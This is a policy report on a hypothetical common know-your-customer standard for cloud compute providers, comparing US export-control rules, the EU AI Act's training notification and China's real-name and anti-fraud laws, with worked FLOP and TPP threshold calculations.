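# What a common compute customer standard would require of China

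## What a common compute customer standard is

A common compute customer standard would be one set of duties for every company that rents out large amounts of computing power, whether in China, the United States or Europe. Each company would have to identify its customers, keep records of what they use, and tell an authority when one of them trains a very large AI model. No such standard exists as of December 2026. Western governments have put parts of one into law, researchers have proposed fuller versions, and China has rules, made mostly for other purposes, that cover some of the same duties.

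### Who rents compute, and from whom

Compute is short for computing power, which here mostly means the power of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A training run is the single long computation that produces a model. For the most capable models, it takes thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months, which gives governments something to look for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to oversee than the other ingredients of an AI model because chips are physical objects that an authority can detect, count and stop someone from using. Only a few companies make the best chips. Algorithms are much harder to control because anyone who has a copy can make another.

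Many developers rent their compute. Suppose a fictional AI company in Shenzhen needs 2,000 advanced accelerators for 90 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips would cost the company more than $60 million, not including a building or electricity, and it might not need them after three months. So it rents them through a reseller.

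Up to four parties take part in such a deal. The compute provider, a cloud company or data-centre operator, runs the machines. The reseller buys time on them in bulk and sells it on. The customer signs the contract for that time, and the end user is whoever the computing is done for. In the Shenzhen case, the provider invoices the reseller and may never have heard of the AI company. The AI company may not be the end user, since it might be training the model for its parent company or a client.

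The chip trade illustrates how quickly end customers become hard to trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a handful of large distributors that sell mostly through small resellers scattered around the world. Buyers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies. If a customer standard bound only the provider, and only with respect to its direct customer, it would identify a reseller but not the reseller's customers.

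Some of the largest users of compute never rent it. Heim and colleagues count Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the world's biggest operators of computing infrastructure, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and several of these companies train AI models on their own machines. The scheme Heim and colleagues propose would therefore apply the duties to internal use as well. Without that provision, a standard would cover the Shenzhen start-up that rents compute but not the large companies that use their own.

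### An idea from banking

The phrase "know your customer" comes from banking. US law requires banks to identify their customers and the people behind those customers, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations that its members put into effect through their own laws. A compute standard would probably work the same way, with countries agreeing on one text and each implementing it through national law.

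Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, applied the idea to AI in detail, after Microsoft had called for something similar. They proposed that the US government require compute providers to check any customer who rented enough compute to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, then one of the largest. They proposed this because Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips that US export controls barred them from buying, and because the government had no systematic view of who was training the most powerful models, at home or abroad.

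Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much compute each customer has used. A provider would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, carry out the checks before the customer crossed it, and cut off access if the customer reached it unchecked. The checks would cover the company's registration, directors and tax number, as well as the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its key people and owners. The customer would also state in general terms what the compute was for. Egan and Heim admitted that this stated purpose is hard to verify, because a provider that respects the customer's privacy does not look at the code or the data.

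They advised against banning all Chinese customers. They thought a ban would lose American cloud companies business and push China towards its own chips. They also reasoned that a provider can end a rental at any moment but cannot take back a chip that has been exported. US policy has since gone further than they recommended. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026), issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls. It restricts large rentals by any company headquartered in China, even one not suspected of wrongdoing.

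Egan and Heim's proposal influenced both policy and research. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 sought to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. The order is no longer in force, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites it as the working precedent for customer checks on compute.

A standard that includes China would have to drop one part of the 2023 design. Egan and Heim wanted providers to report "high-risk" customers, and their warning signs included strong links to a "country of concern" (owners based there, board members with ties to it, internet addresses or large flows of data that lead there). They chiefly had China in mind. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept those terms, so a common standard needs a reporting trigger that is the same for everyone, and the size of the training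 run is the obvious candidate.

Critics doubt that customer checks achieve much or are lawful. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. This objection is stronger against policing how models are used than against monitoring how developers train them. The same paper points out that training customers are few and large and commit to long jobs, while the use of a finished model is spread across vast numbers of small automated requests. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports a different objection, that customer checks in the cloud conflict with privacy law. Heim and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that privacy law such as the EU's protects individuals far more than companies, and the customers in question are companies.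 But the home address of a company's owner is personal data, and the checks that Egan and Heim describe would collect it.

### Four duties that can come apart

Heim and colleagues distinguish between keeping a record and reporting it to a government. The distinction matters a good deal for China, and it helps to carry it further and split the hypothetical standard into four duties:

1. Identify the customer. Before the rental begins, the provider establishes which company it is serving and who the beneficial owners are, meaning the natural persons who in the end own or control that company. The US definition that Egan and Heim borrow covers anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. For the Shenzhen company, somebody has to look past the reseller.
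2. Keep records. The provider stores who rented which chips, when, and for how long. Most of this already sits in its billing system. Heim and colleagues expect that in many cases it would stay there unless an authority came with a warrant or a similar legal demand.
3. Report large training runs to one's own government. Here the provider, or the customer, sends a notice without waiting for anyone to ask.
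4. Share some of this abroad. The government passes part of what it has learned to another government or to an international body.

Each duty depends on the ones above it. A record is of little use if the name in it is false, and a government cannot pass on a report it never received. The earlier duties do not depend on the later ones, so a country can accept only part of the list. With identification and record keeping alone, the information normally stays inside the company. Reporting gives it to the country's own officials. Foreigners see it only if the government shares it abroad, and what a foreign rival could learn from it is a separate and difficult question.

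China and the West could therefore adopt identical duties to identify, record and report without exchanging any files. Each side would then have to trust that the other was applying them. Finance has a partial answer in the Egmont Group, which exists alongside the FATF and through which 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. Egan and Heim wanted an intergovernmental body for compute that would share information about risks and align standards. Heim and colleagues also thought that oversight would fail without wide international adoption, because AI developers would move to wherever rules were loosest, but they left the legal side of this to later research.

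Other proposals would require much more. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above a set size and monitor smaller ones, with inspectors given physical access to chips. They say the political will for it does not exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats customer checks as one component of a system that could halt large training runs worldwide. A customer standard of the kind described here would let governments know roughly who is training what and decide how to respond, but would not itself forbid any training.

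On the Chinese side four authorities matter most:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and reviews certain data before a company may send it out of the country.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecommunications and cloud services.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the national police, including the police who deal with computer crime and network security.
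- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service.

### How large is a large training run?

A duty to report large runs needs a unit. The usual one is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on the kind of number that AI models use. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the similar names cause a lot of confusion. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula by which a provider could work out a customer's total:

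FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of accelerators

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice.

US export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,840, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. That corresponds to about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (990 × 16 = 15,840).

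Suppose the Shenzhen company's 2,000 accelerators are H200s. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. With utilisation at 50%, the figure that Scher and colleagues assume in their own cost estimates, the sum is

990 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 7,776,000 × 2,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The rental is therefore big enough to produce a serious model, but it falls just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold often used in existing and proposed regulation.

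That result depends on the number format. If the company trains with 8-bit numbers, an H200 performs about twice as many operations per second and the total doubles to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. The company would still use the same chips and be billed for the same 4.32 million accelerator-hours, so a provider who cannot see its code may not know which figure is right. Avellar and Grunewald would let providers fall back on billed hours and a default utilisation. A common standard would have to specify both that default utilisation and the number format, or two countries could follow the rules and still count the same run differently.

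TPP avoids this problem because halving the length of the numbers cancels out the doubled speed. The 2,000 H200s come to 31.7 million TPP under either format. The November 2026 rule sets its limit at 12 million TPP in total for a data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s reach that limit. TPP doesn't account for time, so the company's total would be the same if it rented the chips for an afternoon. TPP therefore suits a rule about how much capacity a customer may have at once, but a rule about training runs has to count FLOP.

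Neither unit depends on who made the chip. Huawei's 910C has a TPP of 12,032, so 2,000 of them would total about 24 million TPP and, on the same assumptions as before, about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Export controls reach only hardware under US jurisdiction, whereas a common standard would cover a training run on Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre just as it would cover one on Nvidia chips in Virginia.

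Any fixed threshold will become outdated as developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute, so Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews. Customers may also evade a published threshold by splitting up their orders. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to split theirs, a practice known as structuring. The Shenzhen company could likewise rent 1,000 accelerators from each of two providers, and each provider would see a job of under 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers prefer one tightly connected cluster to two separate ones, which discourages this to some extent. Egan and Heim's main remedy was for providers to share information about their customers, but they warned that US competition law might be an obstacle even between American companies. If one provider were Chinese and the other American, the information would also have to cross a border.

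## The Western duties China would be asked to match

As of December 2026, there is no single Western text that China could sign. The United States requires chip exporters and data centres to find out who owns their customers, mainly to keep Chinese companies from getting large amounts of advanced compute. A wider American plan to identify foreign cloud customers and report the largest foreign training runs was proposed in 2024 but not adopted. The European Union has a reporting duty in force, but it applies to the developer of a model, not to the company that rents out the machines.

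### The November 2026 rule

For years, US export law restricted the sale of chips but not the rental of time on them. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside export controls, and it took the same view in 2014. The new rule doesn't fully abandon that position, but it narrows the gap by making the export of a chip depend on who will later use it remotely.

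*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute, defined as more than 12 million TPP, to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. BIS reviews licence applications case by case rather than banning these transactions outright.

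Suppose the Shenzhen company rents its 2,000 H200s in a data centre near Osaka. At 31.7 million TPP, the rental is far above the limit. Whoever exports the chips to Osaka needs a licence if they know about the plan. If the chips are already there before the Shenzhen company rents them, the data centre's owner or operator needs the licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster adds that building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content does not apply.

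The text of this control applies to data centres "wherever located" and depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of the Shenzhen company counts as Chinese. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the control more narrowly, as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

The rule may also cover an independent Singapore company if it is working for a Chinese one. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026) reports that it applies to a customer known to be training, helping to train or supplying a model for a Chinese company. It still applies if the customer goes through a reseller, since it covers both direct and indirect access.

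The headquarters test is older than the rule. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes guidance BIS issued in May 2026 stating that companies with a Chinese parent have needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world since November 2023. 日本時事新聞 reports that BIS also maintains its existing rules already covered rentals in which a Chinese company is the main remote user and takes more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster finds the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 are an obvious reason to contest them.

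**Linked data centres.** The 12 million TPP can be in one building or spread over several. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A purely digital link is enough, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one Chinese customer over four linked sites. The customer may still be able to split its own order. If the Shenzhen company rented 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators, each would supply about 11.1 million TPP and have no reason to know about the other two. The law firm says companies should comment on the threshold and on how TPP is added up.

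The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through a chain of other companies. This is the closest current US law comes to the identification duty in a common standard. The check is narrower, but a data centre must trace ownership a long way to rule out a Chinese owner, so its file may end up much like the one a common standard would require.

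**The exception for recommender systems.** A Chinese online retailer or social media company may use the compute without a licence for software that ranks and recommends products or posts. BIS reasons that this use doesn't pose the same threat to national security. According to 日本時事新聞, the system must exist solely to rank, filter or recommend on the basis of users' behaviour, and anything that generates new text, images, audio, video or software falls outside the exception, even if it also makes recommendations. The use must be reported to qualify. However, the same accelerators can run either kind of system, and the provider can hardly verify which one the customer is running. Egan and Heim saw the same weakness in any stated purpose.

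A data centre that was already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a data centre that expects to buy new American chips every year or two, even though it would keep the chips it already owns.

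The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent need no licence if the exporter files a report. According to 日本時事新聞, the report lists the name, address and telephone number of every party to the transaction and of its ultimate parent, the destination, and the chip's product name, classification and TPP. It does not identify the companies that later rent the chips, and neither the report nor the licence requirement makes companies report training runs.

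The reports take little work to prepare. BIS expects a net increase of about 970 reports a year, which it estimates would take 440 hours in total, or less than half an hour each, and cost $16,720. Identifying every large customer and its owners would take much longer than filing the reports.

BIS issued all this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual consultation. Companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change. BIS has announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so a negotiator would have to persuade them as well as the Commerce Department. Under the rule, third-country governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter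 limits on the chips they can buy.

American official texts now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote in the rule, the change follows Executive Order 14434. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, and the term does not indicate how capable a model is.

### Customer checks as a condition of sale

A separate US rule already makes customer checks a condition of selling some chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security ended its presumption of denial for sales to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as the H200. It now reviews these sales case by case if they meet conditions that, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, include sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party, and know-your-customer and remote-access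 safeguards.

Oddly, under the combined rules, BIS could review a licence application for H200s case by case if the chips went to the company in Shenzhen, but would presume against the sale if they went to its subsidiary in Singapore. If the subsidiary rented the same chips from someone else, the November rule would bring back case-by-case review.

The January rule is a useful precedent for a common standard because it lets a Chinese buyer get something it wants in return for controls on who uses it. But the US government alone sets the conditions and can change them, and China receives no comparable information about American users.

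### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

The most complete American model of a customer standard is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 and that never took effect. It combined requirements from two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and disappearing before investigators could identify them. It told Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 added reports on AI training.

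US cloud companies would have needed a written customer identification programme. For each foreign customer they would have collected at least:

- the name and address, and for a company also the place of incorporation and the names of the beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with dates and times

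The company would have kept these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. It would have sent Commerce a yearly certification describing its checks, but would not have routinely sent the records themselves. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same kind of programme, and the American cloud company would have had to make sure they did. In the Shenzhen case, somebody would therefore have had to identify the customer behind the reseller, if the compute ultimately came from an American company.

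A cloud company would also have had to report a training run to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of accelerator, and the measures that protected the finished model from theft. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a large, tightly connected cluster in one data centre, and Commerce was to refine it. The Shenzhen company's 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about a thirteenth of that, so its cloud provider would have had to identify the company but not report its training run.

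Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 and did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training-run report. He left his own 2021 order in place, and Commerce could in principle still use it to finish the customer-identification half of its proposal, but appears not to have done so. The revocation also removed the basis for a second proposal, from September 2024, which would have required American developers and the owners of very large clusters to report to Commerce every quarter.

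The 2024 proposal would be an awkward template for China even if Commerce revived it. It covers only foreign customers, so an American company could rent the same cluster and train the same model without any of these checks. If China copied the text word for word, Alibaba would have to identify its American customers and report their training runs, but it would have no such duties for the large Chinese developers, which matter far more to an outside observer.

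California's Senate Bill 1047 came closer to a neutral rule. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, domestic or foreign, who rented enough compute to train a model the bill covered, and to ask what the compute was for. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### The Remote Access Security Act

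The November rule applies to exports of chips. If an American company buys accelerators in the United States and installs them in Virginia, it exports nothing, so a Chinese company that rents them over the internet seems to fall outside the new licence requirement. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let Commerce close this gap by controlling access to restricted chips over a network, as well as their physical export.

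The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate, where the Banking Committee handles export controls, and appears to have stalled there. The design of the November rule also suggests that the bill has not become law, because BIS would have had little need to regulate remote access through the chips if Congress had already given it direct power over that access. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it.

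The Act would give Commerce the authority to set a customer standard for foreign users, but it does not itself specify what customer information to collect or what threshold to monitor. The size of the House majority suggests that both parties support using that authority to restrict Chinese access.

### The European Union asks the developer

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must notify the European Commission if training the model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It must do so within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Because developers have to reserve compute in advance, they often know before training begins. This duty has applied since August 2025. From August 2026, the Commission can enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

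The Act uses "provider" to mean the model's developer, not the company that supplies the compute. A cloud company that only rents out machines has no duty under these provisions to identify the developer or report the training run. The developer has to notify the Commission only if it offers the model in the EU, even if it trained the model in Frankfurt. A Chinese developer that trains in Guizhou and offers a model above the threshold in Europe owes the same notice as an American one, even if it releases the model openly.

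This is the easiest Western duty for China to match, because it treats developers of every nationality alike and doesn't require cloud companies to hand over a customer's file. It also settles the problem of number formats, since the developer knows which one it used. Its weakness is that the Commission relies on the developer to report itself. A report from the compute provider would be a rougher estimate, but it would come from a second party with its own billing records. A common standard could use both reports and have an authority investigate any large discrepancy between them.

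### Denial and shared oversight

The strictest duty in force in the West is meant to keep compute away from China. According to the rule behind it, the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from the listed countries to train advanced models with American chips. On the day the rule was released, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

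China cannot usefully match a duty of that kind. If it adopted the text as written, Chinese data centres would need permission to serve Chinese companies, and if it swapped the nationalities, they would need permission to serve American companies, which have plenty of compute at home. Nobody would learn more from either version about who is training the largest models.

Denying compute to Chinese customers also discourages accurate records. A Chinese customer that names its owners truthfully under the November rule may lose its compute, so it has a reason to hide behind a shell company or a friendly reseller. It would have much less to lose by answering truthfully under a standard that only required identification and a report. Denial is hard to separate from identification and reporting when the same provider handles both. Beijing would have to assume that ownership records its companies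 supplied for shared oversight could become evidence in a US export case, and it would probably want a binding limit on such use before agreeing to anything.

Banking shows that countries can cooperate on customer checks that also serve sanctions. A bank uses much of the same customer file to look for money laundering, under internationally agreed rules, and to enforce its own government's sanctions, which other countries may reject. China belongs to the FATF even though the United States sanctions Chinese companies. But sanctions apply to particular names, and most Chinese companies can still hold a bank account. The November rule applies to every company headquartered in China above the threshold, which leaves far fewer Chinese customers with anything to gain from cooperating.

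Case-by-case licensing would let BIS treat a verified identity and a training-run report as reasons to grant a licence, much as it already attaches customer checks to H200 sales. That would be a change of policy, and it would meet resistance of the kind seen in Moolenaar's statement. The alternative is to leave the export rules alone and build the common standard from the neutral parts of the other measures: the customer fields of the 2024 proposal, applied to domestic customers as well, and a reporting threshold based on size, as in the EU.

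| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who bears the duty | What triggers it | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule, licence (in force) | The exporter, or the data centre's owner or operator if the use changes later | More than 12 million TPP for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country | BIS, through the licence application |
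| November 2026 rule, ownership checks (in force) | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories | Dealings that the new controls may cover | The company keeps the file; BIS sees what an application or investigation brings out |
| November 2026 rule, recommender exception (in force) | The party relying on the exception | Large-scale compute used only for commercial recommendations | BIS |
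| November 2026 rule, five-country report (in force) | The exporter | Advanced chips going to a US-headquartered company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | BIS |
| January 2026 rule, customer and remote-access safeguards (in force) | The parties to the chip sale | An application to sell H200-class chips to China under case-by-case review | BIS, through certifications |
| 2024 proposal, customer identification (apparently never finalised) | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer opening or holding an account | The cloud company keeps the file; Commerce gets a yearly certification |
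| 2024 proposal, training-run report (legal basis revoked) | US cloud companies | Knowledge that a foreign customer may be training a large model useful for cyberattacks | Commerce |
| Remote Access Security Act (passed by the House only) | Nobody directly; Commerce would gain power to set duties | Remote access by foreign users to controlled chips | Commerce, if it wrote such rules |
| EU AI Act, notification (in force) | The model's developer | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training for a model offered in the EU | The European Commission |

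## Identifying the customer under China's real-name rules

A cloud provider in mainland China must already identify each customer before serving them. This duty applies to Chinese and foreign customers alike, whereas the 2024 American proposal covered only foreign ones. It also has no size threshold, so it covers a student who rents one accelerator for an afternoon as well as a company that rents thousands. But the provider has no general duty to look beyond the name on a company's business licence and find out who owns the company, whom a reseller is serving, or what the compute is for.

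### Two laws and two drafts

China's general real-name rule is in its Cybersecurity Law, adopted in 2016. The rule was Article 24 until an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, and is now Article 26. In *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the article covers companies that connect users to a network, register domain names, set up telephone service, or offer services "such as information publication or instant messaging". These companies must require true identity information when they sign the agreement or confirm the service, and must refuse service to anyone who doesn't provide it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* notes that the amendment changed the penalties but not companies' obligations.

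Article 26 does not mention cloud services, so a company that rents out accelerators could argue that its business has little in common with instant messaging, although the words "such as" leave the list open. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国反电信网络诈骗法* (2022), leaves much less room for argument. Its Article 21 names server hosting, server space rental and cloud services, and applies the same rule that providers must refuse service to anyone who does not give their true identity. The law, in force since 1 December 2022, aims to stop fraud, but Article 21 covers every user of these services, not only suspicious ones.

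Renting accelerators over the internet is a cloud service in the ordinary sense, so Article 21 very probably covers the Shenzhen company's rental. It does not cover Alibaba's own training runs, because it concerns services for users and Alibaba signs no customer agreement for those runs.

Two drafts from 2026 would add to these duties. In July the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published a draft revision of the basic rules for internet information services, open for comment until 2 August. The revision would expand the rules from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). A summary by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), lists a duty to carry out timely "dynamic verification" of registered account information. This means that the provider checks the information again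 while the account is in use, not just at sign-up.

This is probably a smaller change for compute than it sounds. The lawyers 射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues (2026) point out in *China Legal Update* that other Chinese rules already regulate identity checks and account management, and that the draft mainly moves these requirements into the basic regulation. It is also unclear whether the revised rules would cover compute rental. The version now in force, 国务院's *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), defines an internet information service as one that provides information to users over the internet. A company that only rents out chips for training hardly fits that definition. Unless the final text uses a wider one, the repeated checks might apply to people who use the Shenzhen company's chatbot but not to the account through which the company rents its accelerators.

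The other draft matters more for compute. In January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security released a bill on preventing cybercrime (NPC Observer, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, 2026). Anyone who signs up for server hosting or rents server space would have to register their true identity, the address where the equipment is installed, and the "scope of use". The bill would also ban supplying certain services, including the pooling and rental of compute, to a person the supplier knows is committing offences online. That ban would not by itself require providers to ask customers any questions. Nie (2026) writes in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* that the bill is likely to become law by late 2027, though economic ministries may get some details softened.

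### Opening an account

Neither of the two laws in force lists the documents a cloud customer must show. Each provider decides for itself, so the procedure varies.

**A person.** A Chinese citizen can give a name and identity-card number. Since 15 July 2025, a state service has made this unnecessary in some cases. Under the Ministry of Public Security's (公安部) rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), a person can apply for a code of letters and digits that corresponds to their identity but contains no readable personal details. They can use the code, or a credential based on it, to prove to an online service that they are a real, identified person. The fraud law makes the service voluntary.

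This could complicate a common standard, because a provider that relied on the code might hold no name, only a string of characters that the state can match to a person. The second of the four duties, keeping records, depends on the provider having something useful to keep. The standard would have to specify whether the code is enough or the provider must also store a readable name.

**A Chinese company.** The state code is for individuals, so a company has to prove its identity another way. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud in China is run by the Chinese company 21Vianet, tells business customers they need a state-registered business licence. The licence gives the company's name, registered address, line of business and legal representative, the person who can sign for it. It also has an identification number, which a provider can look up in the government's public company register to check quickly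 whether the company exists and the details match.

The lookup does not show that the person opening the account acts for the company. Copies of a company's licence are easy to get, because companies routinely give them to suppliers and landlords. The fraud law makes it an offence to open an account by impersonating someone or inventing an agency relationship, but Article 21 does not specify how the provider should detect this. It refers only to requiring customers to *provide* true information. Microsoft reads Chinese law as requiring providers to verify that information, and the cybercrime bill would make that duty explicit for network accounts.

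A foreign company that isn't registered in China has no Chinese business licence. Under Microsoft's wording, it would probably have to sign up through a Chinese subsidiary or partner. Other providers may accept foreign company documents, because the law requires a true identity but not a Chinese one. If the company uses a subsidiary, the provider's file will contain the subsidiary's licence but may not name the foreign parent. China's rules are therefore a poor way to find out which foreign groups use Chinese compute, which Beijing would presumably want a common standard to reveal.

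A customer that also runs a website must register separately with MIIT, under 信息产业部's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005) or the licensing rules for commercial services. According to Microsoft, the customer must also file with the local police within 30 days of the site's launch, and 21Vianet may suspend access if the customer does not. The CAC's July draft would require internet access providers to check a customer's approval number before connecting its online service. Because these requirements depend on what the customer offers to the public, they do not apply to a company that only trains a model and puts nothing online, however much compute it uses.

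Once the account is open, the provider must check the customer again if it detects signs of fraud, and can restrict or suspend the account. It must help the police when they lawfully collect evidence. The Cybersecurity Law also requires it to keep network logs for at least six months.

The fines for skipping the identity check are small compared with the value of a large rental. A provider that refuses to correct the problem, or whose case is serious, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan under the Cybersecurity Law. The fraud law allows fines of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, about $735,000 at the exchange rate CSET gives, plus up to 200,000 yuan for the managers responsible. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the Shenzhen company's 4.32 million accelerator-hours would cost $8.64 million, so even the maximum fine would be less than a tenth of the contract's value. Both laws also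 allow the authorities to suspend the provider's business or revoke its licence, which a large cloud company would fear far more than a fine.

### China's customer file and the American one

The table compares what a provider would know about a customer under the 2024 American proposal and under Chinese law.

| Information | 2024 US proposal (never took effect) | Chinese law in force | Chinese drafts of 2026 |
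|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign customers only | All customers | All customers |
| Name | Yes | Yes, before service begins | Repeated checks on accounts |
| Address | Yes, with place of incorporation for companies | No separate requirement; a business licence shows the registered address | Installation address, for hosting and network lines |
| Means and source of payment | Yes | Not required of cloud providers | No clear change |
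| Email and telephone | Yes | No separate requirement | No clear change |
| Network addresses | Yes, with dates and times of use | Network logs, which may include them | No clear change |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | Required of banks, not of cloud providers | No change for cloud providers |
| Intended use | Not among the minimum fields | Not required for renting compute | "Scope of use", for hosting |
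| A reseller's customers | Foreign resellers run the same kind of programme, and the US provider makes sure they do | The reseller probably has its own identity duty; it need not pass names up | No clear change |
| Retention | Two years after the account closes or was last used | At least six months for network logs; neither law sets a period for the identity file | No clear change |

The Chinese file contains few contact details, but a Chinese telephone number is stronger evidence of identity than an American one. Telephone companies must register the real identity of every subscriber, so a number usually leads to a person the state has already identified. If the police or MIIT link a number to fraud, internet companies must check the accounts opened with it. The American proposal would have required a foreign customer's email address and mobile number, but these may not lead to an identifiable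 person.

Providers might delete their logs before an inspector needs them. A network log from the first day of the Shenzhen company's 90-day rental may be gone about three months after the rental ends. If an inspector first became suspicious when the finished model appeared a year later, the provider could lawfully have deleted all its logs of the job. It would probably still have the contract and invoices, but a common standard should not depend on that.

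The largest difference is over the beneficial owner. Chinese law has the concept but applies it to finance. The fraud law makes banks and payment companies identify beneficial owners when a customer opens an account and for as long as the customer stays. The *金融机构客户受益所有人识别管理办法* (2025), issued by the central bank, the People's Bank of China (中国人民银行), has set out how to do this since 20 January 2026. It requires a financial institution to understand a corporate customer's ownership and control structure and take reasonable steps to verify who its beneficial owners are, with more effort where the risk is higher.

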